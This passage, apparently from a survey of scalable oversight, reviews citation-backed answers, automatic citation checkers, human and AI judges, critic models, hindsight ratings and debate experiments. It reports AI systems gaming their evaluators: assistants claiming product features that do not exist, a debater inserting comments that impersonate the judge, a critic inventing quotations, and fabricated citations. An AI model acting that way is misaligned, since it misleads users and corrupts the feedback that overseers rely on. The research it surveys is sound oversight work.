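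An experiment on the worst case would have to let the debaters look for those claims. They could choose which part of an argument to dispute, see how judges had ruled on similar points and practise until their success rate stopped rising. Researchers would then report judges' accuracy both on the questions the debaters had learned to seek out and on a random sample. For the ibuprofen question, a debater might discover that judges reliably accept a genuine sentence from a health site, even though it is about a different painkiller. A judge could then decide every debate on the ibuprofen question wrongly while scoring well on hundreds of other medical questions.

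## Tools that check sources and reasoning for the judge

A judge can have the evidence on the screen and still misread it, for example by accepting a genuine sentence about the wrong painkiller. Many of the aids researchers have built address an earlier problem, that the judge often has no evidence on the screen. Others point out an answer's flaws or show what happens to someone who follows it.

### Answers that quote their sources

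In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model searched, opened pages, copied passages it might need, and wrote an answer from them. Raters compared two answers to the same question, each with its passages. They rated how trustworthy the sources were, marked how well the passages backed each claim, and then chose the better answer.

The team chose not to ask raters to do their own research because it considered the truth of an arbitrary claim too difficult and subjective for them to settle. It thought they could much more easily judge whether a passage supports the claim. The raters, most of whom had degrees, agreed with one another about the better answer 73% of the time.

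In 56% of comparisons, raters preferred the best model's answers to those written by people using the same browser. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 75% of its answers were true, a higher share than GPT-3 achieved without a browser. But it sometimes quoted very poor sources. For example, when asked whether wishing for something in a dream makes it happen, it answered that people can make a wish come true by the power of thought.

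Raters also recorded information about provenance that the training did not use. The reward model learned only from their final preferences, because training it to predict the other ratings as well did not significantly improve its accuracy. A rater's distrust of a source therefore affected the training only if it changed the rater's final preference.

A few months later, a DeepMind team built a similar system called GopherCite, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022). Their software forced the model to copy quotations exactly, so raters could rely on the wording, as judges could in the debates with checked quotations. Raters decided whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. On a selection of factual search queries, 80% of answers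 passed both tests. The figure rose to 90% when the system declined to answer just under a third of the questions, those where its confidence was lowest.

A supported answer can still be false. On TruthfulQA, 59.3% of GopherCite's answers passed both tests, but only 22.2% were true and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Raters marked this answer as supported, although they had been instructed to reject answers they knew to be false. Their comments suggest they could see that such claims were not literally true.

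Menick and colleagues point to a deeper cause, which is that hardly any page denies that Red Bull makes people grow wings, so there is nothing to quote in support of the true answer. An honest answer to the ibuprofen question is easier to support, because health sites do warn about the combination. The bad answer has to show that no interaction exists, which is hard to do with one quotation, and a rater who applied the rule strictly would reject it.

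A true quotation can also be selective. Nakano and colleagues admit that their procedure rewards references that raters find convincing, even when these misrepresent the evidence as a whole. Menick and colleagues give the example of a study that several other teams failed to replicate. A rater who sees only the quotation cannot know about the failures. Both groups suggest debate as a remedy, since an opponent could quote the other studies.

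A quotation also doesn't show how the system reached its answer. GopherCite has web pages in its context throughout, but it writes its claim before picking a quotation, and its designers did not try to ensure that the claim was based on the quotation.

### Scoring citations automatically

An AI-written research report may contain hundreds of claims, far more than a rater could check against their sources. Developers therefore have a second AI model fetch each cited page and check whether it supports the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) gives scores from two such tests. In one, which used 100 PhD-level research tasks, the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In the other, which used tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity, the best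 system scored only 65% for citation quality. The newest systems may well do better.

These scores can be too high because they don't account for cited pages that don't exist. The same paper reports that between 3% and 13% of the web addresses examined were fabricated. If a system invents 10% of its links and 90% of the rest support their claims, only 81% of all its links support their claims.

The checkers vary a good deal. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers agreed with an AI checker 69% of the time about whether a claim had full support, and 75% of the time about single citations. In 85% of the disagreements about full support, the checker accepted a claim that the researchers did not. Some of the disagreement came from one system whose claims were hard to interpret. Without that system, agreement rose to 75% on full support and 81% on single citations.

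*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) reports better results for clinical claims paired with exact quotations. The checker agreed with one human annotator on 91% of 70 pairs and with the other on 89%, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. In every disagreement, the checker was stricter. Both annotators accepted all 30 pairs that it rated fully supported. The task was probably easier, since comparing a claim with one quotation takes less interpretation than comparing it with a whole page.

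Results from two other papers fall within this range. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a small OpenAI model classified five kinds of citation failure and agreed well with the majority of three annotators, with a kappa of 0.79 to 0.88 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared several checkers with people. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one annotator had accepted, while Grok 4.1 Fast tended to be lenient.

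In training, a lenient checker is more dangerous than a strict one, because a strict checker rejects some good answers while a lenient one rewards the system for the unsupported claims it misses. Errors also add up across the citations in an answer. If a checker is right about each citation 75% of the time and its errors are independent, it will be right about all seven citations in the bad ibuprofen answer only 13% of the time. If it is right about each citation 90% of the time, that rises to 48%.

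Even a perfect citation checker would test only whether the cited page supports the claim. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) object that citation checks treat support from one text as support from the scientific consensus, and fail to catch sources that are outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that covers every step from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source. An automatic checker opens the link, which most people don't do, but it doesn't search other sites to find out who is behind the page.

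### What people do with a browser and twenty minutes

If quotations can mislead judges, perhaps judges should look things up themselves. Gabriel Recchia and six colleagues tested this in *Confirmation bias*, after re-examining a 2022 experiment that had made human oversight look easy. In that experiment, Samuel Bowman and colleagues had people answer hard questions while chatting with an AI model. The pairs did better than either the people or the model alone, and Bowman's team thought that cross-examining the model had helped.

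Recchia and colleagues suspect a more mundane explanation, that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy does better than the person or the model alone as long as each knows things the other doesn't, but it stops working once the model knows everything the person knows. The transcripts also suggest this explanation. On questions of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly sent the model 4.5 messages on average, while those who answered incorrectly sent 5.6, and accuracy was highest among those who sent none. The same pattern could arise because people ask more about questions they find hard. It did not appear in the reading-comprehension task, where people didn't have time to read the whole story and so had little knowledge of their own to use.

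The team's first experiment used questions that laypeople were unlikely to know. Each of the 192 participants answered four, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question GPT-3.5, which had chosen the right answer to exactly three of the four. The extended version of *Confirmation bias* reports that people were right 55% of the time before questioning GPT-3.5 and 71% of the time after about seven minutes per question. They would have done slightly better, at 75%, by always accepting its original answer.

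Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but it did make them more accurate on the questions the AI had got wrong. The team had not planned that comparison, so the result needs replicating, but it fits the idea behind debate, since these participants had seen a case against the AI's answer before they started asking about it.

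The main experiment gave judges much better conditions. The researchers hired 106 British freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave a first guess, read an answer by GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without using any other AI. They knew that the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and 75% were correct. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to research for each answer, which GPT-4 had written to help them check it.

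The freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. Neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer. In the first wave of participants, the list made people slightly less accurate. In the second, where each correct answer earned a $15 bonus, it made no measurable difference.

After 20 minutes of research with access to the whole web, people were more confident on average in GPT-4's answers than they had been after only reading them, even when the answers were wrong. Confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value.

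A search that turns up nothing against an answer is a reason to trust it a little more. Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time, and research exposes 40% of its mistakes without ever raising a false alarm. Somebody who finds no contradiction should then be

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6) ≈ 83%

sure of the answer. In the other 40% of wrong cases, though, confidence should fall to zero, so average confidence in the wrong answers should drop from 75% to 50%. However much people trust the AI to begin with, those who weigh what they find correctly should on average lose confidence in its mistakes. The freelancers gained it, which supports the diagnosis in the paper's title.

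Their own explanations show that this happened because many treated the absence of a contradiction as confirmation, or became surer of the whole answer after confirming part of it. One who could not follow a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". The AI-written lists also contributed in the group that had them. Experts who reviewed the lists for the 12 wrong answers thought only 39% of the suggested points were likely to lead a layperson in a useful direction.

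Having access to sources is therefore different from checking them. The freelancers opened pages, but they had already learned what to look for from the AI's answer, and they often lacked the knowledge to recognise a contradiction. The fact checkers in Wineburg and McGrew's study had an easier question, since they only had to find out who was behind a site, whereas the freelancers had to decide whether an exception to the hearsay rule applied. The researchers had also reworded questions so that nobody could find the answer by searching for the text. Someone checking whether ibuprofen interacts with an ACE inhibitor is much closer to the fact checkers' position, so the result applies more to specialist questions than to facts that a good reference site states plainly.

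Ten more people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while another two scored 50% and 58%. With only ten people, this could be luck, but it suggests trying a different order, in which judges do their research before seeing the AI's answer.

Debate has worked better than consultants who argue for the wrong answer half the time. But Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method with human judges had worked better than simply letting the judges hear from a leading AI that argues for the answer it prefers. They caution that they tried only two simple methods and did not test longer debates.

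### Critics that point out flaws

The freelancers' lists showed them where to look, but a critique also identifies what is wrong, so the judge has a specific claim to confirm or reject. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to criticise summaries of short texts. People who read its critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. The critiques also helped with summaries that human writers had made misleading on purpose.

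Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, applied the idea to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They trained a critic with RLHF, and people preferred its critiques of naturally occurring mistakes in AI-written code to those by human reviewers 63% of the time. The critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless.

The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. Human reviewers who worked with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, so they filtered out some of its false reports.

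Invented flaws matter most when real ones are rare. Suppose ten of 100 answers contain a serious error. A critic finds the error in eight of those ten, but also invents an error in 18 of the 90 sound answers. Only 8 of its 26 complaints (31%) are genuine, so a judge who believes every complaint will reject more good answers than bad ones. Critics are well suited to code because a reviewer can often run it to see whether a reported bug is real. A complaint that an answer misreads a medical study is harder to confirm, unless the critic quotes the line of the study it relies on.

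Huang and colleagues ran a similar test with evidence attached. They recruited PhD-level specialists in fields such as public health and control theory, each of whom had published at least one paper on the subject they were checking. The specialists proposed research questions and checked claims in AI-written reports on them. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and four in five of these contained a planted error, such as a citation to the wrong source or an overstated conclusion.

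Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, so they must have missed or mislabelled nearly a quarter of the planted errors, if not more. An AI checker then examined the same claims. Where it disagreed with a specialist, it submitted its own verdict with evidence, and the specialist decided which case was stronger. After four rounds with increasingly capable checkers, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%.

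This is the largest improvement from any aid discussed here, and it came from specialists in the subject. They chose between their own written case and the checker's, with evidence for each. We can't tell from the final accuracy how much of the gain came from weighing that evidence and how much from deferring to checkers that were usually right. The specialists also had several chances to reconsider. The procedure doesn't correct errors that the person and the AI share.

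### Rating an answer after its consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that RLHF itself is flawed because people often judge advice before they know how it turns out. A rater who calls advice helpful is predicting what will happen to somebody who follows it, and the advice influences that prediction. For example, a shopping assistant that promises a wonderful television gets a good rating if the customer rates it before using the television.

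Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation delays the evaluator's rating. A real or simulated user first acts on the assistant's advice, a second model simulates the outcome, and the evaluator then gives feedback. The assistant gains less from raising false hopes because its words do not affect the simulated outcome.

The team trained small Llama models as shopping assistants, some on immediate ratings and others on ratings given in hindsight. During training, another AI model gave the ratings instead of people. Then 200 people used the trained assistants. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the assistant about products whose features they could not see. They rated the assistant once after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement.

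| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The first assistant had learned to claim features that the products did not have. Its customers would have done better to buy nothing, which counted as zero benefit. Before the outcome, customers rated the two assistants almost equally, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

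Raters in this scheme never have to assess a source, so it is attractive for judges who ignore sources, but the simulation must get the outcome right. Checking a television against a list of features is easy, but a model that fails to account for the interaction between ibuprofen and ACE inhibitors will simulate a patient whose back feels better and whose kidneys are fine. Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight generally reduces misalignment even when the outcomes come from the AI's own world model, because the assistant cannot improve the simulated outcome by persuading the rater. This removes the reward for misleading raters, but it doesn't correct mistakes that the simulator and the assistant share. The assistants were also small, and the people in the study chose from a short menu of questions with prepared answers.

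### Checklists, rubrics and expert raters

Researchers have used checklists for raters more often than they have tested them. *WebGPT* had raters complete a checklist and then apply a rubric, which listed scoring criteria in order of priority: unsupported information, whether the answer dealt with the question, and irrelevant material. For most of the project, though, the software required every step only 10% of the time and otherwise required just the final vote. Nakano and colleagues did not measure how the votes would have differed without the checklist.

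The same team gave raters a very different instruction when it compared the model's answers with popular answers from Reddit. It removed all the references, hired new raters, and told them to use a search engine for any claim that was not obvious. The raters preferred the model's answer in 69% of comparisons. The answers were different from those in the main evaluation, so the result cannot show which instruction produces better judges.

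GopherCite's developers instead selected their raters, taking training data only from people who reached 85% agreement with the researchers' own preferences on a set of test items. This should remove careless raters, but not mistakes that the researchers also make, and it may even favour people who share those mistakes.

Expertise helps in some tasks, and seems to have helped the researchers who voted on SciArena, but it has limits. The specialists in the *DeepFact* experiment had published in the field, chosen the reports they felt surest about and knew that their full pay depended on hidden tests. They still got about four in ten of the hidden claims wrong, perhaps because checking a claim requires going back to the particular paper it relies on, as well as knowing the field.

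Recchia's team trained GPT-4o on 72 records of how the two best judges had researched their questions, hoping the model would learn to produce useful research. This worked no better than asking GPT-4o the questions directly.

Several other ideas remain proposals. Nakano and colleagues suggest training on questions chosen to make the system fail, while paying close attention to how raters judge whether sources are trustworthy. Raters could also be taught lateral reading, which has worked moderately well with students. Another option is a rubric with one definite question, such as whether a health authority confirms the claim. An answer would be rejected if the rater left that question blank. This would probably be enough for the ibuprofen question, but nobody in these studies tried it.

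### The cost in judges' time

| Task | Judge's time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two answers with quoted passages (Nakano and colleagues) | About 10 minutes per pair | Raters agreed with each other 73% of the time |
| Question an AI about a problem (*Confirmation bias*, first experiment) | About 7 minutes per question | 71% right, against 75% for the AI alone |
| Research an AI's answer online (*Confirmation bias*, main experiment) | About 20 minutes per question | 73% to 74% right, against 75% for the AI alone |
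| Check a claim in a specialist report (Huang and colleagues) | Up to several hours for a hard claim | 61% right on hidden tests |

Judging by this table, quotations seem worth the time and money they take. At ten minutes each, the roughly 21,500 comparisons for *WebGPT* would have taken about 3,600 hours, and doubling the time per comparison would add another 3,600. The freelancers in Recchia's main experiment spent about 1,700 hours on research, at $17.50 per question, and ended up no more accurate than the AI they were checking. More time does not improve verdicts if the judge spends it collecting support for an answer already on the screen.

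A person judging a long report has time to check only some of its claims. Checking 200 claims at ten minutes each takes about 33 hours. If an automatic checker flags 30 of them and the person examines only those, the work falls to five hours. The person then never sees the other 170, including any false claims the checker accepted. Examining a random 20 of these would add a little over three hours and give a rough idea of how many errors remain, if the person can recognise them.

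## AI judges in place of people

If human feedback goes wrong because people seldom check sources, one possible remedy is to use AI judges instead. An AI model could open all seven links under the bad ibuprofen answer before a human rater had finished reading the answer, and it doesn't get tired or lose pay by working slowly. But an AI judge opens links only if its developers give it a browser and tell it to use it, and it makes predictable mistakes of its own.

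### From human rater to AI grader

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the model in training writes an answer, a second language model reads the question and the answer, and its verdict becomes the reward. Unlike a reward model, which only returns a number, an AI judge follows written instructions and can usually reason in words before it decides. In the Google DeepMind experiment behind *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the judge gave eight separate verdicts on each answer, and the reward was the share that were favourable.

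In a blog post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team says it expects the use of AI judges to spread because no program can check for good writing or research taste, and a single attempt by an AI agent can run to millions of tokens, far more than a person could read in time. The team expects current models to grade the next generation, while people design the rules, audit the results and revise the procedure.

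An AI judge starts out as a model of human writing, and its developers have usually tuned it on human preferences too. If people like answers with headings and links, the judge has had two chances to pick up the same taste. An early comparison, *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Chen and colleagues, 2024), fits this account. Fake references and rich formatting swayed both AI and human judges, according to the summary by Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*

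AI judges also have biases that people don't share. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes a study by Lee and colleagues in which AI judges gave lower scores to answers that expressed uncertainty, while human judges did not. Fein and colleagues found the same bias in reward models. Training a chatbot with an AI judge could therefore make it more overconfident than training it with human raters.

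### Order, length, tone and invented references

Lukassen and colleagues tested two judges from 2024 (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each judge compared two answers, one of which the researchers had reason to consider better. The team then changed something that should not affect the verdict and asked again. A judge may give different verdicts on the same prompt by chance, so the team subtracted those changes. The table shows the remaining changed verdicts per 100.

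| Change to the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | Five judges from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of the answers | 37 and 21 | 1 to 6 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 and 3 | 1 to 6 |
| Pad the better answer | 7 and 4 | 10 to 19 |
| Add an invented citation to the worse answer | 13 and 12 | 9 to 32 |
| Add an invented citation to the better answer | 7 and 14 | 26 to 35 |
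| Rewrite either answer in an emotional tone | 17 and 30 | 29 to 38 |

Every judge had instructions to ignore the order and length of the answers. Order now has almost no effect on the newer judges, but they overcorrect for length. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, while all five newer judges penalised them, much as some newer reward models do.

Tone had the largest effect. When the better answer was rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, the newer judges' support for it fell by 55 to 77 percentage points. Some of this drop may be reasonable, since both answers in these pairs were correct, the better one's main advantage was clarity, and an angry rewrite can be harder to follow. The test did not cover a confident tone, and the dislike of hedging is better evidence about that.

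The newer judges also penalized answers with invented citations. Many of these citations were easy to doubt, such as a quotation from a Nelson Mandela interview on "independence and growth" in an answer about young birds leaving the nest. Suspicion is sensible there, but it led judges to reject the better answer over a citation that did not change its content. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) reports a similar reaction in seven models. Adding an invented citation to a true claim made every model more likely to deny the claim, by 3 to 22 percentage points.

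Citations that look genuine can have the opposite effect. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) gave judges pairs of answers with the same content, but added source labels and blocks of evidence to one of them. The correct verdict was a tie. GPT-5.5 chose the answer with the additions 86% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash chose it about half the time. Extra length did not explain the preference, and source names were among the strongest triggers. As with the AI judges that Hou and colleagues tested, the verdict depended on how a reference looked. The seven links in the ibuprofen answer lead to real pages, so they are more like these additions than like the Mandela quotation.

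When AI judges were told strictly enough to ignore citations, worse answers stopped winning because of them, but the judges also began to declare ties between answers that differed in quality. In 91 of 100 such pairs, both human annotators had preferred the plain answer because its reasoning was more complete. Zhao, Wang and Chen recovered nearly all of these verdicts by using one model call to rewrite both answers without their citation styling and a second to compare the rewrites. This would remove the unearned advantage of the seven links, but the judge would still be comparing the answers without the contents of the linked pages.

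Some AI judges are also influenced by who an answer is attributed to. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured answers labelled "expert", followed by "human" and then "AI". *When AI reviews science* (2026) describes an AI referee that scored identical papers differently depending on whether one added sentence attributed them to a world-leading laboratory or a lesser-known institution. A system that learned this could get higher scores by claiming credentials.

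### What seeing an answer does to a judge

Many AI judges can solve a problem and still approve a wrong solution to it. Zhou (2026) demonstrated this in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* with small Qwen models and school mathematics problems. A terse answer format left the model little room to reason, which kept its accuracy near 20% and gave it many mistakes to exploit. The model wrote four answers to each question and judged them itself, without seeing the correct answer. Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted, and used a hidden answer key only to measure the outcome.

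After two rounds of this, the judge passed 94% of answers, up from 72%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. The wrong answers became shorter and tidier, but their arithmetic was still wrong. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by three percentage points and the judge did not become more lenient. As in the control experiment by Wen and colleagues, the problem came from the reward rather than the training method.

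A little arithmetic explains how far such a judge can overstate a model's ability:

pass rate = a·t + (1 − a)·f

Here a is the model's accuracy, t is the share of right answers the judge accepts, and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts. In one of Zhou's runs these were about 0.20, 0.97 and 0.91, so the judge passed 92% of answers. The pass rate can exceed accuracy by at most 1 − a, which happens when the judge accepts everything, so fooling the judge adds little to the pass rate of a model that is usually right. When Qwen models could reason at length and got 76% to 88% of problems right, the pass rate exceeded accuracy by only 9 to 13 points. The danger is greatest on problems near the limit of a model's ability, where people also need the most help.

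Judges that had played no part in the training also accepted many of the same wrong answers. A Llama judge accepted 57% of them, up from 48% before the training, and a Gemma judge accepted 92%, up from 76%. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges that had to be unanimous still accepted 55% in the most favourable run. Training the model against that panel taught it to satisfy all three judges at once, and the panel then accepted 73% of its wrong answers. The three judges' opinions were evidently not independent, even though the models came from different companies.

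When told to recompute the solution, the Qwen judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. Making it write down its own answer before comparing cut this to 1.2%, even though the candidate answer was visible throughout. The judge could solve 93% of these problems by itself, so it had the ability to catch the mistakes, but seeing a finished answer led it to agree.

Writing an answer first helps only judges that can produce a good one. On programming problems, it helped larger judges but hurt the smallest, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The freelancers in *Confirmation bias* were probably in the same position as the smallest judge, since they often knew too little to give a good first answer. Zhou's fix also needs answers that a program can compare exactly, so it suits arithmetic better than essays. Two of five training runs with a Gemma model showed no sign of judge hacking, so it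 was not inevitable.

### Judges with and without the source

Debate is another way to keep a judge from agreeing with whatever it reads. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* tested this on nine sets of questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro served as debater and consultant, and the judges were four models, three of them weaker than Gemini 1.5 Pro. The debaters could read an article the judge could not see for some questions, while everyone had the same information for others, such as those on mathematics and general science.

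Debate beat consultancy on both kinds of question when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. When the article was hidden from the judge, debate also beat the harder baseline of the judge answering alone, except with the weakest judge, Gemma 7B. But every judge did better still when it could read the article. Information is lost when debaters select quotations from a source, so a judge that can read the source should do so.

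When no information was hidden from the judge, debate gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer directly. It helped GPT-3.5 slightly, made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro and hurt Gemma 7B. These are old models, and the team suspected that their training had prepared them to answer questions rather than to follow a debate.

The team also looked at cases in which the consultant argued for the answer it preferred, which is closer to how a chatbot behaves. The judge found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. When the consultant faced an opponent, the judge caught far more wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. That can be a good trade for training, because a strict judge can be safer than a lenient one.

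### Verification and testimony

Experiments with newer models show more clearly when an opponent helps. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all of which a computer can mark. A strong model proposed a solution, and a critic, another copy of the same model, agreed or disagreed with it and gave reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. Neither the proposer nor the critic had to argue against its own assessment, so the comparison is fairer to consultancy than most.

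The score, macro-F1, averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge cannot score well by always agreeing. The researchers also reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict to see how often it had worked out the answer itself.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge did its own checking, consultancy → debate |
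|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points, not significant | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points, not significant | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped when the judge checked the critic's claims and the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less with a critic than without one.

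*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes one case of each kind. In the first, a program had to build a tree of a given size, but its test for impossible requests was too weak. Alone, the judge worked through the supplied examples and approved the program. The critic then gave a lower bound that the program didn't account for and an input on which it would fail. The judge rederived the bound, traced the input and changed its verdict. In the second case, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when n was zero. The judge drew up a table of checks, recorded that the program handled zero as a special case, which it did not, and approved it with high confidence.

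The first judge checked the critic's claim against the program. A judge who does this hardly needs to know who made the claim, because the test gives the same result whoever proposed it. The second judge weighed the critique against the other party's account without testing either. Judging this way requires deciding whom to believe, usually on tone, reputation or the number of links.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge must be above a capability threshold, because the least capable judges checked less and reasoned worse when they did check. This threshold does not seem to depend on whether the judge can solve the task. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles and still gained from debate, while gpt-oss-20B could solve 59% of the programming problems and did not. With only five pairs and two kinds of task, it is hard to separate checking habits from general ability.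 One of the gains fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions.

Where debate helped, nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening message. Removing the later rounds changed at most 6% of the verdicts. For grading a single answer, one good critique may therefore work as well as a full debate with less compute. Training could, however, teach debaters to use the later rounds better.

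### Training with an opponent

Debate may stop helping a judge once the debaters have trained against that judge. Google DeepMind researchers tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using problems similar to those in a mathematics competition for strong American school pupils. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model against a fixed judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself.

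In the version without an opponent, the model, called Alice, wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, a second copy of the model, called Bob, criticised the solution before the judge decided. If Alice's reward was r, Bob's was 1 − r, so Bob's reward was higher when the judge rejected Alice's answer. The true answers were used only to measure the results, not for training.

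Without Bob, Alice's accuracy rose and then fell while her reward kept rising. She learned to write in an authoritative tone, to declare problems flawed and to insert comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and increasingly repeated her steps. The judge became careless because the solutions it read had changed, even though an AI judge does not tire.

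With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed about as closely related to the truth as they had been at the start, and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Her best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without an opponent and 77.3% in a version that rewarded her for the true answers. Debate thus closed

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. Two percentage points is a small gain. The team considers the lack of decline more important, and this seems right. On a task without an answer key, nobody would know when to stop the training, and a method that gets worse after its peak could do so unnoticed.

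Bob's instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but the reward trained him to attack nearly everything. He pointed out real gaps, but also quibbled over wording and used bold type and capitals. When the team weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem. The judge often accepted his claims even though it had the problem's text. Letting Alice reply improved the weakened judge's verdicts.

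The team could stop Bob from winning by sheer volume only by limiting his critiques to 150 words, which may also keep him from explaining a subtle error. The blog post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares him to a defence lawyer, who should make the strongest case whether or not the client is guilty. The developers would deploy only Alice, so on this view Bob's lies are tolerable as long as they don't corrupt her reward.

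According to the DeepMind team, accuracy also rose in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. The models in that experiment had nearly mastered the problems before training, so the two results may not conflict.

The DeepMind researchers caution that their result may not extend to subjective areas, where they expect a judge to find it much harder to tell a persuasive or flattering argument from a sound one, because no calculation can settle the question. They also warn that their judge and debaters have similar designs and training, whereas the gap between a person and a more capable AI could cause different kinds of failure. In mathematics, the judge also doesn't need to know where a claim comes from, because everything needed to assess it is on the page.

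### Consistency and shared mistakes

AI judges are cheap and consistent. The five newer judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested cost between $0.31 and $7.28 per thousand comparisons, and they repeated 91% to 98% of their verdicts when shown the same everyday question and answers again. But a perfectly consistent judge can still make systematic errors, for example by always preferring the answer with more links.

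Adding a different AI judge may not help much. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing anything and cost far less than ordinary AI judges. These models were more biased overall, especially towards one position, yet the two kinds of judge changed their verdicts on nearly the same prompts (a correlation of 0.95). Debate does not remove such biases either. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), the judge favoured whoever spoke second in debates on moral and other subjective questions, and tended to choose the same side of a question whichever models argued. In the 2026 experiments by Carro's team, AI judges also differed widely in whether debate helped them.

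The best argument for AI judges is that they can look things up on every question, which no company could afford to have people do. A judge that can't do this may penalise honest sourcing. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes an AI judge that compared research proposals for novelty. The judge counted one system's citations against it because a paper the system cited had already reported the main idea. It credited a system without search tools with novelty, though nobody had checked that system's bolder claims. The paper also describes a judge with as much access to search as the systems it grades. This judge records a claim as unsupported if it finds no match, and people judge a sample of the cases to calibrate it.

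Search matters most for mistakes that the judge and the model share. Suppose a judge writes its own answer first and is right 93% of the time, as Zhou's judge is. It accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself, which on average can happen at most 7% of the time. But if both models wrongly learned from the same web pages that ibuprofen and ACE inhibitors do not interact, they will both make that mistake every time, and the average will not show it. Only evidence from outside the two models, such as a health authority's current advice, could expose the error.

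The order in which a judge works probably matters here too. If it starts with the seven links, it will be reading pages that the answer's author chose. If it searches for the drug combination and writes down what it finds before reading either answer, it will be doing something close to lateral reading, with Zhou's safeguard added. None of these experiments combined the two. An AI judge could do this for every medical question in a training run, but it would still need a way to tell the American Academy of Pediatrics from the American College of Pediatricians.
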